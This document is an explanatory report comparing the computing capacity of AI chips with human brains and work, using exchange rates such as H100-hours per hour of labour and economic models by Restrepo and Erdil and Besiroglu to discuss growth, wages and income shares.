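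Other users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models, and people who make images and video or do research in biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts each person sees, also take a large share. Outside analysts thought these systems used about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Advertisers pay for this computation, so it belongs in paid operations, but like the frames of a video game, it can't sensibly be converted into hours of human work.

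### Training, research and inference

Only inference produces what customers pay for. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024 it used a larger share for research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

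Final training runs are small compared with what the whole stock of AI chips can do. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. All the AI chips sold by mid-2026, running at full speed, could have done it in under five hours.

The split for the whole world is much less certain. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, says that inference will take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, but this is a forecast on a trading news site. OpenAI's even split is a better starting point, though one company's habits may not match everyone else's. It leads to the following rough totals, in millions of H100-equivalents:

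| | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 | 31 |
| Running, with a delay of one to two quarters | 12–16 | 20–25 |
| Doing inference, if that takes half | 6–8 | 10–13 |

The last row is the one to compare with people at work, because research and training are an investment, like building a factory. Another method is to spread their computation over the work that the finished models do. At OpenAI's 2025 split, this would add about one chip-hour of research and development to every chip-hour of inference, which would double the computation behind each invoice. This is a reasonable way to find how much computation a model's work requires in the long run. But it overstates the amount when a company is growing fast, because much of this year's research is for models that will process invoices next year or later. It is also little help in estimating how many more invoices the office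 could process with existing models, since running them again requires no further training.

### Why FLOP/s misleads for inference

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's active weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) from memory and do about two operations with each. If a model has 30 billion active weights of one byte each, an H100, which can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, takes about 9 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so with only one user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

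Operators reduce this waste by handling many requests together, so that the chip reads the weights once and uses them for all the requests. But each request has its own cache, a store of intermediate results from the text the model has already processed. The chip has to read every cache separately, and the cache for a long task can fill much of the chip's memory. If the model is too big for one chip, operators split it over several, which then have to exchange results for every token. The speed of the links between chips can then limit the output.

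Chipmakers have improved arithmetic much faster than memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing, reports that peak computing speed rose about 60,000-fold in two decades, while memory read speed rose only 100-fold. Some newer chips improve memory more than arithmetic. The H200, for example, has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so it still counts as one H100-equivalent.

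In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to account for these limits. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once during long tasks by AI agents. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, the size and speed of memory, the links between chips and the number formats the chip supports. By this measure, an Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200. Its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller (the closely related GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents).

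In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index and found that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak computing grew 2.6-fold, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, accounted for most of the difference. These chips made up half of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 but 73 per cent of its capacity for agentic inference.

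This kind of inference is now very common. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX InferenceXv3* that long tasks with many steps dominate the traffic of companies that run AI models. For short questions, the caches are smaller and the gap between the two growth rates is probably smaller too.

The index leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with the model Kimi K3, it got only about half the output it had calculated. If every chip fell short by the same fraction, the growth rate would not change, but software for new chips often takes time to catch up. The gain from Blackwell was also unusually large. The GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the H200, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, the VR200, to have only about 2.2 times that of the GB300.

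An average H100-equivalent could handle almost 1.8 times as much agentic work in mid-2026 as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6), not counting any improvement in the models. An exchange rate in peak FLOP would therefore have fallen by over 40 per cent that year for such work, even if the accounts office had used the same model to process the same invoices.

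## The share done by chips, measured four ways

The chip share is the estimate for chips divided by the combined estimate for chips and brains. It ranges from about 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent, depending on the measure used.

| Measure, mid-2026 | AI chips | People at work | Chip share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP/s | 4% |
| Work they could do | 16–240 million worker-equivalents | 1 billion knowledge workers | 2–19% |
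| Money | $600 billion a year | $60 trillion a year | 1% |
| Power | 30 gigawatts | 17 gigawatts | 64% |

A worker-equivalent is the chip capacity needed to do as much of a given kind of work as one full-time worker. The work row covers only knowledge workers, while the other rows cover everyone with a job. The work row matters most for output, but it shows what the chips could do rather than what they are doing.

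### Operations

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain and an H100 are equally fast, so the comparison comes down to counting them. Chipmakers had sold about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and there are about 8 billion brains, which gives the chips 0.4 per cent of the total. (With the 15 million that Epoch AI counted in January, they had 0.2 per cent.) About 830 million people are at work at a typical moment, and against them the chips' share is nearly 4 per cent. The same division at both ends of Carlsmith's range for the brain gives very different shares:

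| Human side | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all the time | 28% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| People with jobs, while working | 79% | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| Knowledge workers, while working | 93% | 11.5% | 0.13% |

No choice about how to measure the chips changes their share nearly as much. Counting only the 10 to 13 million H100-equivalents that do inference lowers the share from 3.6 per cent to between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, and rating the chips in 8-bit arithmetic raises the 3.6 per cent to about 7 per cent.

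The operations share indicates how much human thinking the chips could replace if software used computation as well as a brain does. Current software may do much better than that at office work, because most tasks need less computation than the brain figure implies.

### Work

Measuring work requires an estimate of how much chip time replaces an hour of a person's time. Milkweed estimates half an H100-hour, based on a study by METR, a research organisation that gives people and AI models the same software tasks. On tasks the models could complete, about 80 dollars of model use did what takes people 13 hours, or roughly 6 dollars per hour of human work. Amazon's cloud service charged about 12 dollars to rent an H100 for an hour, so Milkweed concluded that 6 dollars paid for half an H100-hour.

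The weak step is the price of 12 dollars an hour, because large AI companies pay much less. OpenAI reportedly spent 16.3 billion dollars on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts its capacity that autumn at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Together these figures imply a price of under 2 dollars per H100-hour. At 2 dollars, the 6 dollars would buy 3 H100-hours, six times Milkweed's figure. Some of the 6 dollars is the AI company's profit, though. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an early 2026 blog post on 01.me, assumes the company keeps 45 per cent, which would leave enough to buy about 1.7 H100-hours.

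The rate also covers only tasks that models already complete, as Milkweed acknowledges. METR found that successful runs usually cost less than a tenth of an engineer's pay. Customers pay for failed runs too, and someone has to find out which runs failed. If a model gets one invoice in ten wrong and nobody knows which, a clerk has to check them all.

Milkweed also makes a mistake about hours, and this one understates the chips' share. At two hours of work per H100-hour, the 4 million H100-equivalents of late 2024 could do 8 million hours of work every hour, which Milkweed compares with a billion knowledge workers. But chips can also run at night and at weekends. Over a 168-hour week they could do the work of 34 million people working 40 hours each, or 3.4 per cent of the billion instead of 0.8, provided the work can wait. Correcting the price as well means each hour of work takes 1.7 to 3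 H100-hours, so the same chips equal 6 to 10 million full-time workers. Milkweed's 8 million is therefore about right, but only because the two corrections happen to nearly cancel.

Epoch AI used tokens instead of prices. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models in autumn 2025. At realistic speeds, these could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation based on the number of ChatGPT messages gave 20 trillion, and Epoch AI's final median estimate was 19 trillion.

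The harder step is deciding how many tokens make a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that standard, OpenAI's models did the work of 80 million people. But on METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which puts the models' output at the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million people, with a 90 per cent range of 400,000 to 300 million. The central estimate implies that 0.2 H100-hours replace an hour of human work, with a range of 0.005 to 3.6.

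Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computation by a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s and got only about 100,000 workers. It calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only 70 times. The gap arises because GPT-5 uses much less computation than a brain for this kind of work. GPT-5 uses between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations for an hour's worth of METR's tasks, while a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour.

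01.me's simpler count assumes that a "digital employee" writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. Eight Nvidia H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent, produce about 3,000 tokens a second. 01.me halves this to leave room for busy periods, so eight chips support 15 employees, and the 3.6 million chips doing inference support 6.8 million. The rate of about half a chip-hour per hour of work matches Milkweed's, but this is weak confirmation because 01.me offers no evidence that 100 tokens a second amount to one person's work.

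In a second calculation, 01.me divides the AI industry's revenue of about 90 billion dollars a year by the price of 160 hours of tokens a month from a leading model, 864 to 1,440 dollars, and gets the equivalent of 5 to 9 million employees. The 6.8 million falls in this range only because it counts agents running at the same moment, which repeats Milkweed's mistake about hours. In 40-hour weeks it would be about 28 million. The two calculations can be expected to differ, because the revenue figure measures what customers buy and the other measures what the chips could supply. 01.me also starts from a world stock of only 6 million chips, far below Epoch AI's figures.

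About 11.5 million H100-equivalents (the middle of the 10 to 13 million) were doing inference in mid-2026. The number of full-time workers they could match depends on which exchange rate one believes:

| Exchange rate | H100-hours per hour of work | Worker-equivalents | Share of knowledge work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 0.2 | 240 million | 19% |
| Milkweed and 01.me | 0.5 | 97 million | 9% |
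| Milkweed's, with H100s at $2 an hour | 3 | 16 million | 1.6% |

Epoch AI's and Milkweed's rates come from models of 2025 or earlier and 01.me's from models of early 2026, so all are somewhat out of date. They also don't show the large differences between kinds of request. In its study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could together write 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000. At 100 tokens a second per agent, that is 200 million agents at once or 5 million. Entering an invoice is a short request, while an agent that has spent all day on a software project sends long ones. By October 2026, Epoch AI expected the chips being built to support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

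Actual use is much lower than capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI companies process about 5 billion tokens a second, including the text their models read. If one token in nine is output, as in Epoch AI's short requests, the models write about 560 million tokens a second. By 01.me's estimate of an employee's output, that would equal the work of 23 million people working 40-hour weeks, or 2 per cent of knowledge work. The share is probably lower, because much of the output goes into search summaries and casual chats that don't replace paid work.

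### Why one exchange rate is not enough

The computation needed to replace an hour of work varies greatly from task to task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. For code and reports, 01.me claims that an agent can produce 10 to 100 times as much as a person, though it gives no source. On OSWorld, a test of working through the menus of ordinary desktop programs, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7 per cent of tasks and people completed 72.4 per cent, but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and a late step can take three times as long as an early one. The accounts office might find that a model needs almost no computation to read an invoice but a lot to type it into an old ledger program.

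For some tasks the rate is infinite. If a clerk has to walk to the warehouse to see whether 40 boxes arrived, no number of chips can replace the walk until a robot can make it. Such tasks limit the chip share, however many chips are built. If models could do only a fifth of the hours in knowledge work, chips would do at most a fifth of those hours, even if they had the capacity of a billion workers.

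Restrepo combines the rates for different tasks into a single share. He measures each skill *s* in compute-equivalent units, CEU(*s*), the computation needed to replace the most computation-hungry task that people with that skill can do. If *H*(*s*) is the number of people with the skill and *Q* is the economy's total computing capacity, then

*human share = Σ CEU(s)H(s) / (Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s))*

and the chip share is the rest. Suppose the most demanding thing the office's ten clerks do is settle disputed invoices by phone, and that a model would need 10 H100-hours to replace an hour of it. Their 400 hours a week then count as 4,000 H100-hours, against 100 for the rented chips. The chip share is 2.4 per cent, although the chips process a third of the invoices. Restrepo values people by their most demanding task because, once AI can do everything and only computation is scarce, people are most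 useful where they save the most of it.

If one of those tasks has an infinite rate, the human share is 100 per cent however many chips there are. The formula therefore applies only to a future in which AI can do every kind of work, and Restrepo doesn't try to measure the rates. For a rough idea of the size of the human side he uses the brain's speed instead, at 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which turns the formula back into the operations measure. At the top of that range, the chip share in mid-2026 was 0.0004 per cent. (His figure for the computing capacity of today's economy, 10^21 FLOP/s, relies on an estimate from 2023. AI chips alone had about 30 times as much by mid-2026.)

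### Money

World output is around 120 trillion dollars a year, and workers receive roughly half of it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that spending on AI data centres would reach 600 billion dollars in 2026, about 1 per cent of what workers earn. The forecast looks reasonable, since American spending on compute alone reached 219 billion dollars in 2025 and was more than doubling each year.

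Most of this money buys equipment that will last for several years. Customers paid much less for AI services, about 90 billion dollars a year in early 2026 by 01.me's count, or 0.15 per cent of what workers earn. (01.me sets this against 50 to 70 trillion dollars of pay for knowledge workers alone. That can't be right, because it would leave almost nothing for the other 2.5 billion people with jobs.)

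The money share shows how income divides between chips and people, but it understates how much work chips do because they are much cheaper. By Epoch AI's figures, an hour of debugging costs 50 to 100 dollars if a software engineer does it and 1 to 10 dollars if GPT-5 does. A dollar spent on the model therefore buys 5 to 100 times as much work as a dollar spent on the engineer, at least on tasks the model can do.

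### Power

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 830 million people at work at any moment use about 17 gigawatts for thinking. The 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI bases its power figures on the chips' maximum draw, and notes that a whole data centre typically needs about twice as much. At that rate, data centres with 31 million H100-equivalents would need about 40 gigawatts. But newer chips use less power per operation, and some of the 31 million were not yet running, so 30 gigawatts is a reasonable round estimate. Dean had forecast 29 gigawatts for 2026.

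That gives chips 64 per cent of the power compared with brains at work, and 16 per cent compared with all 8 billion brains. The shares are high because an H100 with its part of the server draws about 1,300 watts, 65 times as much as a brain that performs the same 10^15 operations a second. A more efficient chip would do more work and lower the power share. 01.me estimates that electricity makes up only about 30 of the 2,950 dollars a month that a business would pay for a digital employee. Power matters here mainly because it limits how many chips can run.

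### When chips would match people

When chips will do half of all operations depends on how far they are behind brains and how fast their capacity grows. If one H100-equivalent does as many operations as one brain, the number of people stays the same, and capacity grows *g*-fold a year, chips will reach parity in log(people/chips)/log *g* years. Eight billion brains are 258 times the 31 million H100-equivalents of mid-2026, so chips would close the gap in 4.7 years at 3.3-fold annual growth or 6.1 years at 2.5-fold. The faster rate comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and covers the years since 2022. The slower rate is Josh You's figure for quarterly sales since 2024.

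| Human side | H100-equivalents needed | At 3.3-fold a year | At 2.5-fold a year | If growth slows after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers, while working | 240 million | early 2028 | autumn 2028 | early 2029 |
| People with jobs, while working | 830 million | spring 2029 | early 2030 | spring 2031 |
| Everyone, all the time | 8 billion | early 2031 | mid-2032 | 2035 |

The last column starts from Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Dean expected limits on advanced silicon production to slow the growth of new capacity after that, to about 1.7-fold a year by my calculation.

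Production would grow by about 25 per cent a year instead of 65, while the chips kept improving by 35 per cent a year. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Dean forecast 18 million by the end of 2025, slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined computing capacity of the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

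Uncertainty about the brain's speed moves these dates much more. Each tenfold increase in the estimated speed delays parity by 1.9 years at the faster growth rate and 2.5 years at the slower, so the dates vary by 8 to 10 years across Carlsmith's ten-thousandfold range. At the slower rate, 2.5-fold a year, chips matched people at work in early 2025 if a brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, and will match them in early 2035 if it runs at 10^17.

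Limited electricity supply could delay the later dates. Dean expected the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, or about 20 per cent a year. If it kept falling at that rate, 8 billion H100-equivalents in mid-2032 would still need about 1,700 gigawatts, or half of the world's electricity by 01.me's figures.

Predictions based on work instead of operations also have to allow for better software. Milkweed's predicted date of 2027 for matching all knowledge workers relies on the cost of inference falling at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If all of that drop came from needing less computation, even the lowest estimate above, 16 million worker-equivalents, would pass a billion in about a year and a half.

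But the accounts office gets the whole saving only if it keeps using a model of last year's standard. If it moves to the newest model each year, because only the newest can handle disputed invoices, it may pay as much per hour of work as before. 01.me expects most companies to do this for now, so it assumes no gain from efficiency until 2028. It then assumes a 14-fold gain by 2030, along with ten times as many chips as in 2026, and puts parity in 2030. (Those two factors give about 950 million digital employees. 01.me reports 1.4 billion without explaining the difference, but either is close to the number of knowledge workers.)

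Altman's forecast that data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028 is harder to check, because he didn't define the term. At current growth rates, there would be 300 to 600 million H100-equivalents by then. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips would do more computation than the brains of all knowledge workers do at work, but less than the brains of all workers do at work. They would exceed all workers if a brain ran below about 4 to 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and all 8 billion people around the clock if it ran below about 4 to 8 × 10^13. Both thresholds are within Carlsmith's range, so even in 2029 it may be impossible to say whether Altman was right.

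## What a rising share would do to growth, wages and the division of income

The argument that AI will matter little for growth while the chip share is small, and a great deal once it is large, has four premises:

- Chips can do the work that brains do, at some finite exchange rate.
- Output rises with the total amount of cognitive work, whether people or chips do it.
- Chip capacity multiplies quickly.
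- The number of people does not.

If all four are true, the rest is arithmetic. Measure what people and chips do in the same unit, such as hours of human work, and add the two together. Then

*growth of total work = chip share × growth of chips' work + human share × growth of people's work*

In the accounts office, chips enter 2,000 of the week's 6,000 invoices and clerks enter the other 4,000. If the chips' capacity grows by 150 per cent, they can enter 5,000, which raises the total to 9,000. The total grows by 50 per cent, a third of 150 per cent, because the chips started with a third of the work.

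The world's chip capacity has recently grown by about 150 per cent a year. At that rate, chips add 0.3 percentage points to the annual growth of total work if their share is 0.2 per cent, 3 points if it is 2 per cent and 30 points if it is 20 per cent. Present estimates of the share cover that whole range. Spending on AI services is about 0.15 per cent of what workers earn, AI models do at most about 2 per cent of knowledge work, and the chips that run them could do 19 per cent at the most generous exchange rate between chip and brain computation.

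The share itself rises as chips multiply. Starting from 2 per cent, and with people doing the same amount of work each year, it would move like this:

| Years from the start | Chip share | Growth of total work over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 24% | 36% |
| 4 | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% |

The chips' share takes 2.7 years to rise from 2 to 20 per cent. The rise from 0.2 to 2 per cent takes almost as long, but chips never add more than 3 percentage points to annual growth during it, so growth statistics would show little sign of what was coming. Better software would speed up the rise. If the computation needed for each task also halved every year, the work done by chips would grow fivefold a year and their share would go from 2 to 20 per cent in about a year and a half.

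### Where the objections apply

The premise that output rises with total work is the easiest to doubt. In the production formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use, 3 per cent more work raises output by only 2.1 per cent if the stock of buildings and machines stays the same, and 30 per cent more work raises it by 20 per cent. The shortfall can be much larger in a single firm. An office whose one accountant can approve only 6,000 invoices can't process more than that, even if it can enter 9,000. Scarce land and materials, slow physical processes and changing tastes could also make output lag behind total work.

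Other critics argue that the exchange rate is not finite for some kinds of work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a set of comments on Restrepo's paper, give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see athletes struggle and achieve. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the same paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a Jewish ceremony in which the family of a firstborn son pays five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly line. Fradkin could imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

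Reserving a few jobs for people would not stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where people insist on human providers for a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only a third. If machines did the other three-quarters in unlimited quantity, output would still rise eightfold. Everyone would move into the remaining quarter, so each task would have four times as many people and output would rise fourfold. The abundance of everything else would then double it. With 5 to 10 per cent of tasks reserved for people and an elasticity of 0.7, which they find more realistic, output would rise several thousandfold or more. Both figures require enough chips to treat the supply as unlimited, and today there are far too few.

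Doubts about power supplies, chip factories or funding affect one number in the formula, the growth rate of chips, but not the reasoning behind it. Hardly anyone disputes that the human workforce will grow slowly, though Fradkin wonders whether advanced AI might make raising children much cheaper.

### Restrepo's model of production

The growth formula assumes that output follows total work. Restrepo derives this relationship from a model in which different kinds of work depend on one another.

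He assumes that researchers eventually develop AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computation, and that computing capacity keeps growing without limit. AGI in this sense makes it possible to replace every worker, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the chips could do. The economy in his model also has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

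Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, and if it doesn't, an extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows, without becoming ever more valuable. He suggests that this kind includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

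The word "bottleneck" caused some confusion. Fradkin attended the conference where Restrepo presented the paper, and says people there wanted Restrepo to use a different term. In everyday use, a bottleneck is a step that AI can't do, such as supplying a bank account number, but in Restrepo's model AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work.

Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck also covers more work than Benzell suggests. Benzell suggests that work is a bottleneck if its elasticity of substitution with other work is 1 or less. If the elasticity is 2, output can grow indefinitely while one kind of work stays fixed, but the value of another hour of that work rises with the square root of output, so it is still a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity, work is supplementary only if other work can replace it perfectly. Other formulas allow much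 more supplementary work, and neither Restrepo nor his discussants measure how much of today's work is supplementary.

### Why chips end up doing all the bottleneck work

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries both gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. By the same reasoning, people should always be able to specialise in whatever chips do relatively badly.

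A simple version of the accounts office shows why the principle gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the office sells settled accounts, each of which takes an hour of entering invoices and an hour of settling disputes. Replacing an hour of entry takes half an H100-hour, and replacing an hour of dispute work takes 10 H100-hours. The ten clerks together work 400 hours a week.

Without chips, the clerks split their time equally between entry and disputes and settle 200 accounts. When the office starts to rent chips, it uses them for entry and the clerks move to disputes, in line with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. At 200 H100-hours a week, chips do all the entry, clerks do only disputes, and the office settles 400 accounts.

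Adding more chips to entry alone would achieve nothing, because the clerks have no time for more disputes. So the office also puts extra chips on disputes, alongside the clerks, even though chips need 20 times as much computation there. Each further account takes 10.5 H100-hours, 10 for the dispute and 0.5 for the entry.

Restrepo's general argument has the same form. If chips did some bottleneck work and left the rest entirely to people, the chips' part would keep expanding while the people's part stayed fixed. The fixed part would become more valuable until it was worth doing with chips too, however much computation that took. Only supplementary work can be left entirely to people, because its value never rises high enough to justify the computation. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. If the other is large enough, it produces both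 goods and sets their relative price, as the stock of chips would in an economy with AGI.

### Why output becomes a sum

Once chips do both kinds of work in the office, a clerk's hour spent on disputes is worth exactly as much as the 10 H100-hours it saves. The clerks' 400 hours are therefore equivalent to 4,000 H100-hours, and

*accounts settled = (H100-hours rented + 4,000) / 10.5*

| H100-hours a week | Accounts settled | Clerks' total pay, in accounts | Clerks' share of income |
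|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 400 | 419 | 381 | 91% |
| 4,000 | 762 | 381 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 4,190 | 381 | 9% |
| 400,000 | 38,476 | 381 | 1% |

Restrepo proves that this happens for any production formula with constant returns. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

*Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s))*

where *Q* is computing capacity, the sum is the computation it would take to replace everyone at their most demanding task, and *A* is the output that one more unit of computation produces. In the office, *A* is 1/10.5 of an account per H100-hour.

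The proof starts by expressing everything in units of computation. When chips can do a task, having a person do it is equivalent to having a little more computation, so people and chips form one pool. With constant returns, output is proportional to that pool. People add the most to it by doing whichever of their tasks would take chips the most computation. Supplementary work that people still do adds another term, but that term can't exceed the value of the computation needed to replace them.

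The human part of the pool stays the same size while *Q* grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing capacity, even without any other kind of technical progress. The growth formula gives the same result when the chip share is close to 100 per cent. In the table, the last tenfold increase in chips raises output 9.2-fold. If chips also do research that makes production more efficient, output grows faster than capacity.

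Restrepo's result identifies what growth would depend on in the long run, but not how fast output would grow or when. If we took the result literally, with chips growing 2.5-fold a year, world output would also grow 2.5-fold a year. But for physical work, Restrepo treats *Q* as a bundle of computation and energy, and Benzell thinks it makes more sense to imagine robots. Such a bundle can grow much more slowly than the number of chips.

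### Growth without constant returns

Thompson and colleagues accept most of Restrepo's reasoning about growth and strengthen it in one respect. They show that the economy could grow without limit even if AI can't do everything, as long as chips can do some set of tasks and expanding those tasks alone can raise output indefinitely. Other activities, such as running races and playing football, could still be done entirely by people.

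The discussants are less willing to accept constant returns. Restrepo's formula has only two basic inputs, labour and computation. If production also needs rare earths or other materials that no amount of work can create, doubling labour and computation will less than double output. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of other limiting resources, such as land and energy. The discussants note that his results would hold in full only if AI replaced these inputs as well as labour.

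Their other objection is that people want different things as they grow richer. Restrepo's formula converts work directly into value for consumers, so constant returns also means that people keep wanting the same things in the same proportions. Richer people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. They can also have all they want of some goods, and want others, such as the best house in town, only because few people can have them. If spending shifted towards work that people insist on having humans do, the chips' share of income would rise more slowly than their share of computation, and might never reach 100 per cent.

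### Labour that investment can build

Restrepo takes the growth of computing capacity as given. Erdil and Besiroglu instead model an economy that spends part of its output on chips. They call growth explosive if world output rises more than 30 per cent in a year, about ten times the usual rate.

Labour is the most important input to production, but a company can't use its profits to make more workers as it can to make more machines. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. That ended around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can replace workers, more output can again increase the supply of labour.

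Their main argument combines this with research into new ideas. If an economy builds a second copy of every factory and staffs the copies with AI, output doubles. If part of that output pays for research, productivity rises too, and output more than doubles. Ideas do become harder to find. An estimate they take from Bloom and colleagues implies that a 1 per cent increase in research effort raises productivity by only 0.32 per cent. Even so, growth keeps accelerating in their model if doubling everything that investment can build raises output by more than about 60 per cent.

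Their second argument needs no new ideas at all. Output depends on labour and capital in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3, as it roughly does in rich countries, and the economy saves part of its output to buy more machines and more AI workers. Using American figures for output, employment and capital in 2019, they find that

*growth rate = 1,262 × saving rate / (cost of an AI worker in dollars)^0.7*

If an AI worker costs 15,000 dollars and the saving rate is 20 per cent, growth is 30 per cent a year. If the brain runs at 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, an AI worker costs ten times as much and growth falls to 6 per cent.

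The 15,000 dollars comes from an arithmetic error. They assume that an H100 runs at 4 × 10^15 operations a second, is busy 40 per cent of the time, and costs 60,000 dollars including three years of electricity. Such a chip does as much computation as 1.6 brains, so the equivalent of one brain costs 37,500 dollars. They appear to have divided the cost by three years of operations instead of one. Their speed for the H100 is also twice the usual 8-bit figure, and correcting that raises the cost to 75,000 dollars. Allowing for the hours when people are not at work then lowers it to about 17,000 dollars, which puts growth at 27 per cent, close to their original result.

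Two of their simplifications matter more. First, they ignore depreciation. By their own formula, if chips and machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year, an economy that saves 20 per cent of its output would spend all its savings on replacements and would not grow. It would have to save 40 per cent, as some East Asian countries have done, to grow by 30 per cent a year. Second, they leave out robots. An industrial robot for spot welding costs about 100,000 dollars, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would fall to about 7 per cent even without depreciation.

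Cheaper hardware, by contrast, would raise growth. The cost of a given amount of computation was halving about every two and a half years when they wrote, and each halving raises the growth rate by about 60 per cent. Better software would have the same effect. They assume that AI software will use computation as efficiently as a brain does, but see no reason why it shouldn't do better.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do most or all of people's work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33 to 66 per cent). They consider anything below 20 per cent unreasonably low. One objection they find more compelling than most is that some tasks, such as general-purpose physical work, could take so much more computation and data to automate than others that the gains would be spread over a long period, but they still think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They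 also doubt that regulation would hold for decades when so much money is at stake. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of its textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled both out.

Their conclusion is closer to Restrepo's than it looks. Output doesn't explode in Restrepo's model because he fixes the growth of computing capacity in advance, and he says that an explosion in output would need an explosion in computation. Benzell makes the same connection, arguing that if machines can do everything, the economy's long-run growth rate depends on how much of its output it reinvests in more machines.

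### The ceiling on pay

Competition in Restrepo's model pays each input what one more unit of it adds to output. In the office, an hour spent settling disputes saves 10 H100-hours, so a clerk earns 10 times the hourly rent of an H100. In general,

*highest possible wage = price of computation × CEU(s)*

An office would pay the clerk no more than the cost of the chips that could do her work. As long as there are disputes to settle, it could not hire her for less either, because another office would gain by offering more. AGI therefore does not push wages to zero. The clerk's pay reflects the value of what the chips would have to stop doing to replace her.

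Chip rental prices give a rough idea of the ceiling. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for a company that rents out chips, gives a median of about $3.39 an hour for chips rented on demand. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price as $5.97 an hour for capacity booked in advance.

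| Computation that replaces an hour of work | At $2.35 | At $3.39 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 H100-hours (entering invoices) | $1.18 | $1.70 | $2.99 |
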